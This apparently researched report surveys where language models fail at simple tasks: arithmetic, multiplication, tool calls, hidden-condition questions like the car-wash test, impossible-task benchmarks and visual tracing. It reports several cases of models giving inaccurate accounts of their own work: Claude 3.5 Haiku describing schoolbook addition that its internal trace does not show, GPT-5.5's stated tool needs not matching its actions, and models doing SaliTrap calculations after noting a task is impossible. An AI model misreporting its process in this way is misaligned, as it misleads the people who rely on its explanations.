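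Writing out the reasoning does not help if the model applies the wrong rule. In *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 because 11 is greater than 8. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) shows GPT-4o making the same mistake with negative numbers, placing −9.8 closer to zero than −9.11.

By late 2025 this kind of error had become rare in standard tests. Almost all the models in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) sorted numbers and found the largest and smallest without error. The decimal comparison is now mainly useful for studying how two readings of the same symbols compete inside a model.

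### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the learned method that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a substitute that is easier to interpret and tracked which internal features influence which others, a technique described in *Circuit Tracing*. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.

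The trace shows two paths running in parallel. One adds rough sizes, so something near 36 plus something near 60 gives something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two paths together determine the answer, though neither does alone. If the first path narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, the only one ending in 5 is 95.

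When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace shows no such procedure. The description and the trace differ because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add separately, by being trained to predict correct sums, which rewards any method that works. A model's later account of a quick answer is therefore poor evidence of how the model reached it.

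In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. Position along the spring gives a number's size, and position around the coil gives its remainder. Turning around the coil can add last digits, much like turning a dial with ten marks. On such a dial, the digit 6 is a turn of 216 degrees and 9 is a turn of 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the mark for 5. The helix and the two paths are different descriptions from different models, but both separate approximate size from exact remainder.

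If the rough path makes an error while the other works, the answer should be off by a multiple of 10, such as 85 or 105. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that when Llama 3 8B added several numbers at a time, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit. This pattern doesn't prove that the model used two paths, since a person who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85.

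### Long multiplication

Multiplication needs many more intermediate results. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the units. Each digit of one number multiplies each digit of the other, and the products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k* belong in column *k*. If *s*ₖ is their sum and *r*ₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right, then

digit *k* of the answer = (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) mod 10

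carry *r*ₖ = (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) / 10, rounded down

"Mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. For 378 × 64 the columns work out as follows.

| Column | Digit products | Sum with carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8×4 = 32 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Tens | 7×4 + 8×6 = 76 | 79 | 9 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 3×4 + 7×6 = 54 | 61 | 1 | 6 |
| Thousands | 3×6 = 18 | 24 | 4 | 2 |

The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the product is 24,192. In *Large Language Models* (2026), a model that answered this question directly gave 24,072. This answer is only half a percent too small, but its third and fourth digits are wrong.

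Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers requires *n*² digit products, 16 for four-digit numbers and 400 for twenty-digit ones, but a model has the same number of layers however long the numbers are. A layer can work on many products at once, but every carry depends on the columns to its right. A model that answers in the usual order, from left to right, must also write the leading digit first, even though that digit depends on carries from columns it has not yet written.

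Dziri and colleagues made this problem well known in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They found that the multiplication accuracy of GPT-4 and other models of the time collapsed as the factors grew longer, and argued that the models matched pieces of calculations from their training instead of applying a general procedure. Small models still become less accurate with longer factors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five of them 16,991 multiplications to answer without intermediate steps. Google's Gemma-4-E2B solved 40% of problems with two two-digit factors, 2.6% with two three-digit factors and 0.8% with a three-digit and a four-digit factor. Qwen3.5-2B did better with two three-digit factors, solving 26.5%.

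Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit matched the right one in being even or odd 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than the digit itself. They found no such effect in the Llama and Gemma models, perhaps because those were wrong too often for any pattern to show. Most adults could not do these problems in their heads either, so failing them without written steps is not an elementary error.

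### A failure to learn, not to fit

A model could fail at multiplication because its layers cannot represent the method, or because training does not find it. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these possibilities in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built around attention. The researchers trained very small two-layer transformers on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers, with the digits reversed so that the units came first.

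With ordinary training, the model got about 81% of the individual digits right but fewer than 1% of the whole answers. It soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, later learned the third-lowest, and never learned the four in between. A twelve-layer model failed in the same way.

The researchers then trained a two-layer model of the same design on problems with written steps, removing a few more tokens of the steps in each round until only the question and answer remained. It reached 100% accuracy while writing only the answer. Its first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the products needed for each answer digit. Another method, which also rewarded the model for predicting each column's running total, raised accuracy to 99%.

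So two layers are enough for four-digit multiplication, and the obstacle was training. Learning only to predict the answer digits gave the model no way to get from its partly right method to the correct one. The twelve-layer model's failure is weaker evidence about large models, since Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95%. It is still strange that this model falls short of 100% on a procedure that children learn, but 95% is far above 1%.

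They attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, meaning that a middle digit depends on many digits spread along the line. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distance comes from writing the problem on one line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, information has to move only between neighbours, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers can multiply by repeating a local step. This shows that layout matters a great deal, but the network repeats the step as often as the problem requires, which a language model cannot do when it answers immediately.

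### What writing out the steps changes

A chain of thought lets a language model repeat steps. To multiply 378 by 64, it can write 378 × 4 = 1,512, then 378 × 60 = 22,680, then add the two to get 24,192. Each line involves only a few digits, and the model can divide a line further if it is still too hard. *Large Language Models* tested a model on three products of this size. The model got one right when it answered directly and all three when its prompt included instructions for working digit by digit.

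A mathematical theory also describes what written intermediate steps add. It compares a network to a circuit, which consists of simple gates arranged in successive rows. The number of rows is the circuit's depth. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length, if the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. Each gate may test whether more than a given number of its inputs are on. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought, meaning without these written steps, in this class. With enough written steps, transformers can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, and with unlimited steps they can imitate any computer program.

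Working out where five cups end up after a series of rearrangements is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. It is easy to solve by following the moves in order, but most theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can solve it for every length of the list of moves, because each move acts on the result of the one before. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on four arithmetic problems, three of them serial in this sense, and found that they could solve those three only with a chain of thought. A few extra steps are not enough, though. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer stays inside TC⁰ if its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Widening the network instead would take an impractical amount of width.

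Theorists have known since the 1980s that multiplication belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Counting letters and comparing decimals belong to it too, so a model's fixed depth does not by itself explain why it fails at these tasks. Some choice of weights could do them, but the errors depend on the weights that training found. Written steps help with multiplication mostly because they replace one hard calculation, which training rarely teaches well, with many easy ones that it does teach well. Each step can still go wrong, so the chance of an error grows with the length of the chain.

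The steps also take time. In the tests reported in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, models without lengthy reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication and division. The models that did better at multiplication and division used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. At 88 tokens per second, the speed of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, a calculation that a pocket calculator does immediately would take about one to six minutes.

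### The calculator objection

An obvious remedy is to let the model run code. One line of Python can count the letters in "strawberry" exactly, and another can multiply 378 by 64. One could argue, then, that these errors are no better a guide to what a model can do with tools than mental arithmetic is to what an accountant can do with a spreadsheet. Larni and colleagues likewise recommend ordinary software for the tasks their models did worst on.

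The evidence partly supports the objection. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested models with and without a calculator on GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with large numbers. The calculator corrected some wrong answers for every model, but it also made some right answers wrong, especially for smaller models, because a word problem requires choosing the right operations as well as exact arithmetic.

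But a calculator helps only if the model uses it when needed. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 and several other models skipped many calls that would have corrected their answers, while Gemma3 and Llama3.2 called the calculator on almost all the problems where it didn't help. GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing the calculator and sometimes used it after reporting no need, so a model's reports don't reliably predict what it will do.

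*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) introduces 18 environments for testing when a model decides to use a tool, with tasks ranging from those it can generally solve alone to those that are impossible without help. The title suggests that models may have more trouble acting on the need for a tool than detecting it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses probes to look for signs inside the network that a tool is necessary, then compares them with what the model does. It also found that asking a model to first judge whether it needed a tool changed its behaviour on up to nearly half of the problems. If models often fail to use information they already have, better training could close much of the gap.

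A developer can also require code for every calculation, so that the model doesn't have to decide when to use it. This works well for multiplying two long numbers, which is obviously a job for a calculator, but less well for comparing 9.11 and 9.9, which looks too easy to need one. The model still has to pass the right input to the program. If it copies "strawberrry" as "strawberry", the code will return an exact count for the wrong word.

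## Familiar patterns that override the question asked

The car-wash question involves no arithmetic or spelling. Wunderlich ran his test for Opper AI, which sells access to many models through one service, and asked each model to choose and give a reason. The models that answered wrongly gave much the same reasons. They said that 50 metres is a short distance, so walking is more efficient, saves fuel and is better for the environment. This is good advice for most short trips, but the models applied it to one that requires taking the car.

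Some answers came close to stating that the car had to be at the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", then chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking there and then driving the car through the wash, even though the car would still be at home.

A right answer could also come with a bad reason. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive", arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, Wunderlich found that it gave the same argument but concluded "walk" every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, answered "drive" ten times out of ten, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro did so four times. Flash Lite may have taken the car into account, or it may simply lean towards driving. We can't tell which from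 a single question.

### How distance changes the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this leaning directly in seven open models. They did not let the models write anything. After the question they added the word "Final:" and read off the probabilities that the model gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word. They then computed a score:

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

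A positive score indicates a preference for walking. The researchers repeated the test at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a car wash, where driving is always right, and once for a coffee shop, where the right answer depends on the distance.

The car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, although a model that let the need for the car decide would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 in every model, and this remained true when the researchers replaced the car wash with a petrol station or a tyre shop. The unstated need to have the car there shifted the score towards driving, but most of the effect of distance remained.

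For example, Qwen3.5-27B's score at 10 metres was 6.1 for coffee and 2.4 for the car wash, so the hidden condition reduced the odds in favour of walking from about 450:1 to about 11:1. The model favoured driving to the car wash only when the distance reached one kilometre.

Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the car-wash question. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six, but it only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9. An average shift of 2.5 towards driving for the car wash was therefore enough to reverse its preference. For the tyre shop, the average shift was only 0.5, and the model chose "walk" in two of six phrasings.

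A positive score for a nearby car wash is a mistake, but a curve that falls with distance is not in itself one, because a long distance is a second reason to drive. The shift also varied more with distance in some models than in others. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 4.9 but was 8.8 at 10 metres. The scores describe only the answer a model would give immediately. GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, where it also had to write a reason, so this method does not reliably predict what a model will recommend in ordinary use.

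To find out how common such errors are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. Its main questions pair a tempting cue, such as nearness or a low price, with an unstated condition that rules out the tempting option. Fourteen models answered 84.2% of these correctly on average. They did well when the obstacle was a flat tyre or a sofa too heavy to carry, but their average fell to 61.5% when something had to be present at the destination, as in the car-wash question. On 19 scenarios that came in several versions with the same right answer, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one.

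### Scoring questions in pairs

A model that always recommends driving would get a perfect score on questions like these, and a model with access to text about the car wash test might too. In an answer published by Opper, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving and cited the AI car wash test itself.

Li and colleagues therefore ask each question in two versions. In the active version the hidden condition applies, and in the removed version a small change takes it away. Someone who wants to wash a car must drive to the car wash, but someone who wants to buy a gift card there can walk. If *C* is the choice that the condition requires, here "drive", the score is

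*S* = P(*C* given Active) − P(*C* given Removed)

Suppose a model answers each version seven times. If it answers "drive" all seven times for the wash and once for the gift card, *S* = 7/7 − 1/7 = 0.86. A model that always answers "drive" gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answers "walk" gets 0 − 0 = 0. Only a model whose answer changes with the condition can score well.

CORE-100 applies this method to 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. The two versions in each pair differ very little. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp". In July 2026, the researchers tested ten models, giving them two options to choose from and running each version seven times. The table shows the results for five of the models and the human raters.

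| | Chose *C*, condition active | Chose *C*, condition removed | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but in 18% of runs it acted on one that no longer did. Li and colleagues call this over-activation. All ten models made this error more often than they missed a condition that applied, so a test with only questions where the condition still applied would have made them all look better than they were.

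The score weights the two errors equally, but one is often more serious in practice. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to the car wash leaves the car unwashed. A user who cares mainly about avoiding missed conditions could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower *S*.

The human score also needs care, because the 22 trained raters who produced it helped decide which scenarios entered the test. At least four of five raters had to agree on the better choice for each version. This removed scenarios that divided people, which raised the human score. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead of 0.009 is also much smaller than the uncertainty in its own score, which ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92. These results therefore don't show that the model is better than people at noticing hidden conditions.

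Most of the conditions the models missed were again of the car-wash type, in which something must be present at the destination. They chose correctly in 73% of runs on these questions, compared with at least 92% on each other type. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of runs and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose "drive" 46% of the time on average. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the active questions of this type, so by July 2026 the failure was no longer common to all leading models.

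Paired questions also revealed a problem with using models as graders. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 answers to mark and a description of the hidden condition. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without that condition as wrong, because it still applied the condition. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors.

### Tasks that cannot be done

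In CORE-100, one of the two options is always reasonable. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when the task itself is impossible. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items. One is a question about how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, with a walking pace, a load limit and a price per trip included. In another, a student plans to study hard the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam whose results are already out. The items contain six distracting numbers on average. A model passes only if it points out the impossibility and does not then supply the calculation or plan.

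Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came first on CORE-100, scored 14.4% and ranked tenth of twelve.

The scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the items. They tested each candidate on one of four strong models and kept it only if that model failed. If the model detected the problem too easily, they had the item rewritten to hide the problem better. Wu and colleagues therefore present SaliTrap as a way to expose weaknesses, not as an estimate of how often models fail in everyday use.

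But this selection does not explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's rank. It was not one of the four models, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were and still ranked highest. The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. CORE-100 asks for a choice between two labelled options, whereas a good answer to a SaliTrap item must decline the user's request. In 33.2% of the items, DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised that something was impossible but did the calculation anyway, more than twice as often as it passed. Some of these answers may do little harm, since a user who reads that a funnel can't hold sand has the essential information. But following that warning with a transport budget is at best confusing.

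Wu and colleagues argue that models fail to use knowledge they have. They retested four models on cases where the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When they removed the story and asked only whether the impossible claim was feasible, for example whether an open funnel can carry sand, all four models passed in more than 90% of cases. When they only hinted that the task might be impossible, Claude Opus 4.6 passed in 60.1% of cases and the other three in about 90% or more.

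These results show that the models had the relevant knowledge in those cases, as expected, since the researchers had selected cases where the models had already noticed the problem. The experiment reveals much less about the answers that never mentioned it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) provides some evidence about such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash in all 20 trials. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of them. The follow-up question gives a strong hint but adds no facts about cars, so the model must have had what it needed to answer correctly.

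### Improbable answers and irrelevant kiwis

Researchers had linked such errors to next-token prediction well before 2026. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that language models should do worse when the right answer is improbable text. One of their tests used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, but GPT-4 was much more accurate when the message was an ordinary sentence than when it was an unlikely sequence of words. It also did better with a shift of thirteen places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

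Favouring probable text is sensible when the evidence is unclear. A person reading a smudged letter guesses the word that fits, and is usually right. But decoding a cipher requires no guessing, because applying the rule gives the exact answer. The finding suggests that the model did not apply the rule reliably and filled the gaps with probable text. McCoy and colleagues later tested OpenAI's o1, which had learned to write out long chains of thought. It did much better, especially on rare versions of tasks, but still made more errors when the answer was improbable.

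Apple researchers described a related problem in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which altered school word problems. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185, presumably because numbers introduced this way in word problems often need to be subtracted.

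The kiwi error shows that a strong expectation can override the meaning of the question. The Apple researchers went further and took such errors as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning, but that conclusion is too strong. Word problems rarely contain irrelevant facts, so pupils also learn to use every number they are given, and answering 185 would not show that a child can't reason. The strongest models also lost little accuracy when the researchers changed only the names and numbers in ordinary problems.

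Newer models still have some trouble with irrelevant numbers. Across the twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested, the pass rate fell as the number of distracting figures in an item rose, though other differences between the items may have contributed. The kiwi problem gives the model everything it needs, along with a detail it has to ignore, whereas the car-wash question requires the model to supply a condition that nobody mentioned.

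### A model that fails at a solved puzzle

These errors are hard to trace to their source in a large model because nobody can survey everything it was trained on. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) avoided this difficulty by training a small language model on one task, the 15 puzzle. The player puts fifteen numbered tiles in order on a four-by-four grid by sliding tiles into the one empty square.

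Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence, with 16 tokens for the starting board, one for each move, and a full stop when the puzzle was solved. An ordinary program solved a million randomly chosen boards, and the model learned to predict the next token in those solutions. He then tested it on 3,000 new boards. It reproduced the program's exact moves on 2,996 of them, solved two more by another route and failed on two. It couldn't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

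Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where it only needed to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so the errors could not be detected from its confidence.

The error comes from the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so a million random boards will probably include none. The model had seen nearly solved boards, because every solution passes through some, but always after a long series of moves and never at the start of a sentence. It learned to continue solutions like the program's, which is the same as knowing how to solve the puzzle only when the board is like those in its training.

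This is the reverse of how people learn the puzzle, since anyone who can solve a scrambled board can finish one that needs a single move. The puzzle model had too few examples of easy boards, but the explanation for large models is somewhat different. A large model has read a great deal about short trips, and it probably struggles with the car wash question because it has seen so many cases in which walking was right. For both models, training rewarded a pattern that nearly always worked and did little to teach them when that pattern fails.

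### What better prompts can do

The right instructions might lead a model to use knowledge it already has. Jo tested several on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials each. When told to act as an expert adviser, the model still recommended walking every time. Adding details about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, produced the right answer in 6 trials. When a third prompt told the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it answered correctly in 17.

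The model's written answers suggest why this worked. In all 17 successes, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had described it as getting the person there. Stating the goal well seems to have helped in the same way that writing out steps helps with arithmetic.

The improvement did not carry over to a more realistic setting. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo then tested the instructions inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching program, which also told the model to "lead with specifics". With one user profile the model failed all 20 trials, and with another it succeeded in 6. One reply began by recommending walking, then correctly explained that the car had to be there. Jo concludes that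 the longer prompt made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. The reply fits this explanation, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, any of which might have contributed.

Jo's two studies used a single question, so they cannot show whether the successful prompt improved the model's judgement or only made it favour driving. Li and colleagues checked for this with their paired questions. They tried three general instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions for success, and to break the goal into parts. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction gave a statistically reliable improvement, raising *S* by 0.04. On HOB, listing the conditions had raised by nine points the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered the model's *S* by 0.04, because the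 model listed more conditions that didn't exist.

Results were worse with another prompt, to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on active questions hardly changed, but its *S* fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

The same doubt applies to the most encouraging result from SaliTrap. When Wu and colleagues told GLM-5.1 to check first whether the task was physically possible, its pass rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4%. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so the benchmark can't measure whether the same instruction would make the model reject feasible tasks too.

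### The trick-question objection

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes AI sceptics who thought the wrong answers confirmed that AI isn't very intelligent. One reply is that the question is a trick. People normally ask whether to walk or drive only when both are possible, so a cooperative listener may look for a reading that makes sense of the question, such as one where the car is already at the car wash.

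Some evidence supports this. More than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's survey chose "walk". Li and colleagues also appear to have rejected HOB's car-wash scenario for CORE-100 after people rated it. Their rules required agreement on several versions of each scenario, so the rejection doesn't prove that people got the original question wrong, but it suggests that the most famous example is not a very clean one.

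The reasons the models gave do not fit the charitable reading that the car was already at the car wash. In that case, the user could not drive it there, and walking would save no fuel. Yet the models compared walking with driving as if the user could do either, and recommended walking because the distance was short.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions in 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street, and another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for help or call the provider. Tang denies that such questions are adversarial tricks, since any adult can answer them without effort. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Giving the models more time to reason added only about three points.

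Tang did not formally test people, so the claim that they find these questions effortless rests on his own judgement. The results for individual categories are also less certain than the overall result, because each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question, but his total of 300 responses per model implies only three runs. If there were three, the 26.7-point fall he reports for GPT-5.4 in one category when it reasoned for longer is a difference of four answers out of fifteen.

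SaliTrap is more open to the objection because it deliberately rewrote items to mislead models and reported no scores for people. CORE-100 is the least open to it because its questions are short and nearly all the raters agreed on the answers. On CORE-100 questions of the car-wash type, GPT-5.4 chose wrongly more than half the time. These are elementary errors even if the original car-wash question isn't a perfect example of one. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, and asking a newer model the original question would settle little because it is now so well known.

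## Seeing an image and acting in the physical world

Most frontier models accept pictures as well as text. Some of their errors with pictures are more obvious than any in the car-wash tests, because a person can check the answer by looking.

### How an image becomes tokens

In the usual design, software divides a picture into small squares, and a neural network called an encoder turns each square, or each group of neighbouring squares, into a token, which is a list of numbers like the embedding of a word. If every token covers 32 by 32 pixels, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. These enter the context window with the question and stay the same while the model writes its answer. If two ropes cross inside one square and the tokens don't record where each rope goes next, the model can't recover that information in any later step.

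People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, so their eyes jump from place to place, and each look depends on what the last one revealed. In 1967 the psychologist Alfred Yarbus reported that the path people's eyes take over a painting also depends on their task. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of looking active observation. The paper doesn't claim that fixed image tokens rule this out. As a model writes its chain of thought, its attention can shift from one part of the image to another, and an early finding can guide a later one. Experiments are needed to show whether models do this well enough.

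### Following a rope through its crossings

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for this called ActiveVision, which has 17 tasks in three families. The first family involves counting things scattered over the whole picture, such as the loops in a tangle of curves. The second involves following a path step by step, and the third involves comparing shapes or patterns in different places.

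One of the path tasks shows a long rope that crosses over itself, with labelled points along it. The viewer starts at a marked end and lists the labels in order along the rope. This requires keeping one's place, working out which strand continues the path at every crossing, and remembering the labels so far. A single wrong turn can make the rest of the list wrong. Three people did five of these each without a mistake, while none of the six models got any right.

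To make an item, a program draws random curves or shapes and records the correct answer. OpenAI's image generator, GPT-image-2, then redraws this drawing as a realistic photograph, for example of a rope on driftwood. The random positions are meant to stop a model from describing the picture once and then reasoning from the description. Twenty scattered dots have 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 relations between pairs, far too many to describe in a sentence or two. The redrawing could have spoiled some pictures, but people could hardly have done so well if this had happened often.

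Each task has five items, 85 in all, and only an exactly correct answer counts. The three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 did best of the models with 10.6%, but scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and programming, got 3.5%.

Under exact scoring, one wrong step fails the whole list, so a viewer who took each of six steps correctly 90% of the time would get only 53% of the lists right. But on the three tasks that require a complete ordered list, no model got a single list right at any setting, and most answers had gone wrong by the first or second step. Zhang and colleagues had expected models to typically fail by guessing the endpoint without following the path in between. The early errors look more like guessing than like careful tracing with an occasional slip, though the answers alone aren't enough to determine how a model arrived at them.

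In one of the other two families, models typically counted too few objects, and the share they missed grew with the number of objects. In the other, they compared two panels and tended to answer that nothing differed. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference in two of these comparison tasks.

### More reasoning, and programs that look

Longer reasoning helped little. From its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5's cost per item rose nearly a hundredfold, while its score rose from two items to nine. It also got two items right without the picture, so at the lowest setting the picture gave it no measurable help. Written steps help with multiplication because all the digits are in the question, but in ActiveVision the model first has to get the facts from the image.

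Zhang and colleagues then tested three coding agents, which are models in a harness that lets them write and run programs. The agents could crop the image, measure parts of it and look at the results.

| Correct answers | All 85 items, without tools | All 85 items, with code | 25 path items, without tools | 25 path items, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 43 | 0 | 10 |
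| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of three people | 81.7 | – | 25 | – |

Code raised the scores to between 24.7% and 50.6%. It helped most with comparisons, since a program can cut out a template and measure it against each candidate. Tasks involving paths stayed hard, and no agent counted the tangled loops correctly. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per item, compared with about half a minute for people, and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per item.

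The agents also failed to notice when their programs went wrong. In one task the viewer counts the enclosed regions in a network of lines. For a connected network there is a formula:

regions = lines − junctions + 1

The picture had 77 lines and 68 junctions, so the answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. GPT-5.5's program had trouble with the texture of the cobblestones and found only 67 lines and 56 junctions, which gives 12. The formula and arithmetic were correct, so the missing junctions could be discovered only by looking at the picture.

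In another case, a Claude agent's program misclassified a shadowed hedge in a maze as a corridor and drew a route through it. The agent inspected the drawing and concluded that the route never crossed a hedge. Writing a program to compensate for poor vision is of limited use if the agent has to check the output by eye.

ActiveVision is a small test with five items per task, so one lucky answer raises a task score by 20 percentage points, and the ranking of the models without tools means little. Three participants are also too few to show how adults in general would do. But neither problem could explain a gap as large as the one between 96.1% and 10.6%. The more serious limitation is that all the models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

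### Newer models and older tests

The available evidence suggests that Astra sees better than its predecessors. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested it in September with five other frontier models on 55 vision benchmarks. Astra matched people at reading text in images (98.1 against 98.0) and at spatial reasoning in two dimensions (96.0 against 95.8). At counting it scored 82.7, while Claude Fable 5 scored 69.6 and people scored 94.0. It was further behind people in visual recognition (77.0 against 98.9). The 55 benchmarks did not include ActiveVision, so these results don't show whether Astra can follow a rope.

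An edited picture can look right but contain errors. When asked to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, Astra and the image generator it directs turned four pins into five and changed the lettering on a banner. Rasheed and colleagues found that frontier models were generally weakest at tasks that required exact output, such as measuring depth or restoring a damaged image.

Tests of very simple seeing go back to *Vision language models are blind* (2024), which used questions a sighted person would almost never get wrong. Several early benchmarks of this general kind no longer separate the best models. Zhang and colleagues consider MMVP, MMStar and CV-Bench largely solved. All three were built to exclude questions that a model could answer from the text alone, so the higher scores probably reflect improvement in reading images.

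*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to visual tasks that small children can do. Rasheed and colleagues tested Astra on both BabyVision and the 2024 test but published only averages over groups of benchmarks, which don't show whether Astra now matches an adult, or a child, on either test.

ClockBench tests the reading of clock faces, with 720 questions about 180 clock designs. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, people read the valid clocks correctly 90.1% of the time. The best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4, was right about half the time (50.1% in the report's summary and 50.6% in its main text).

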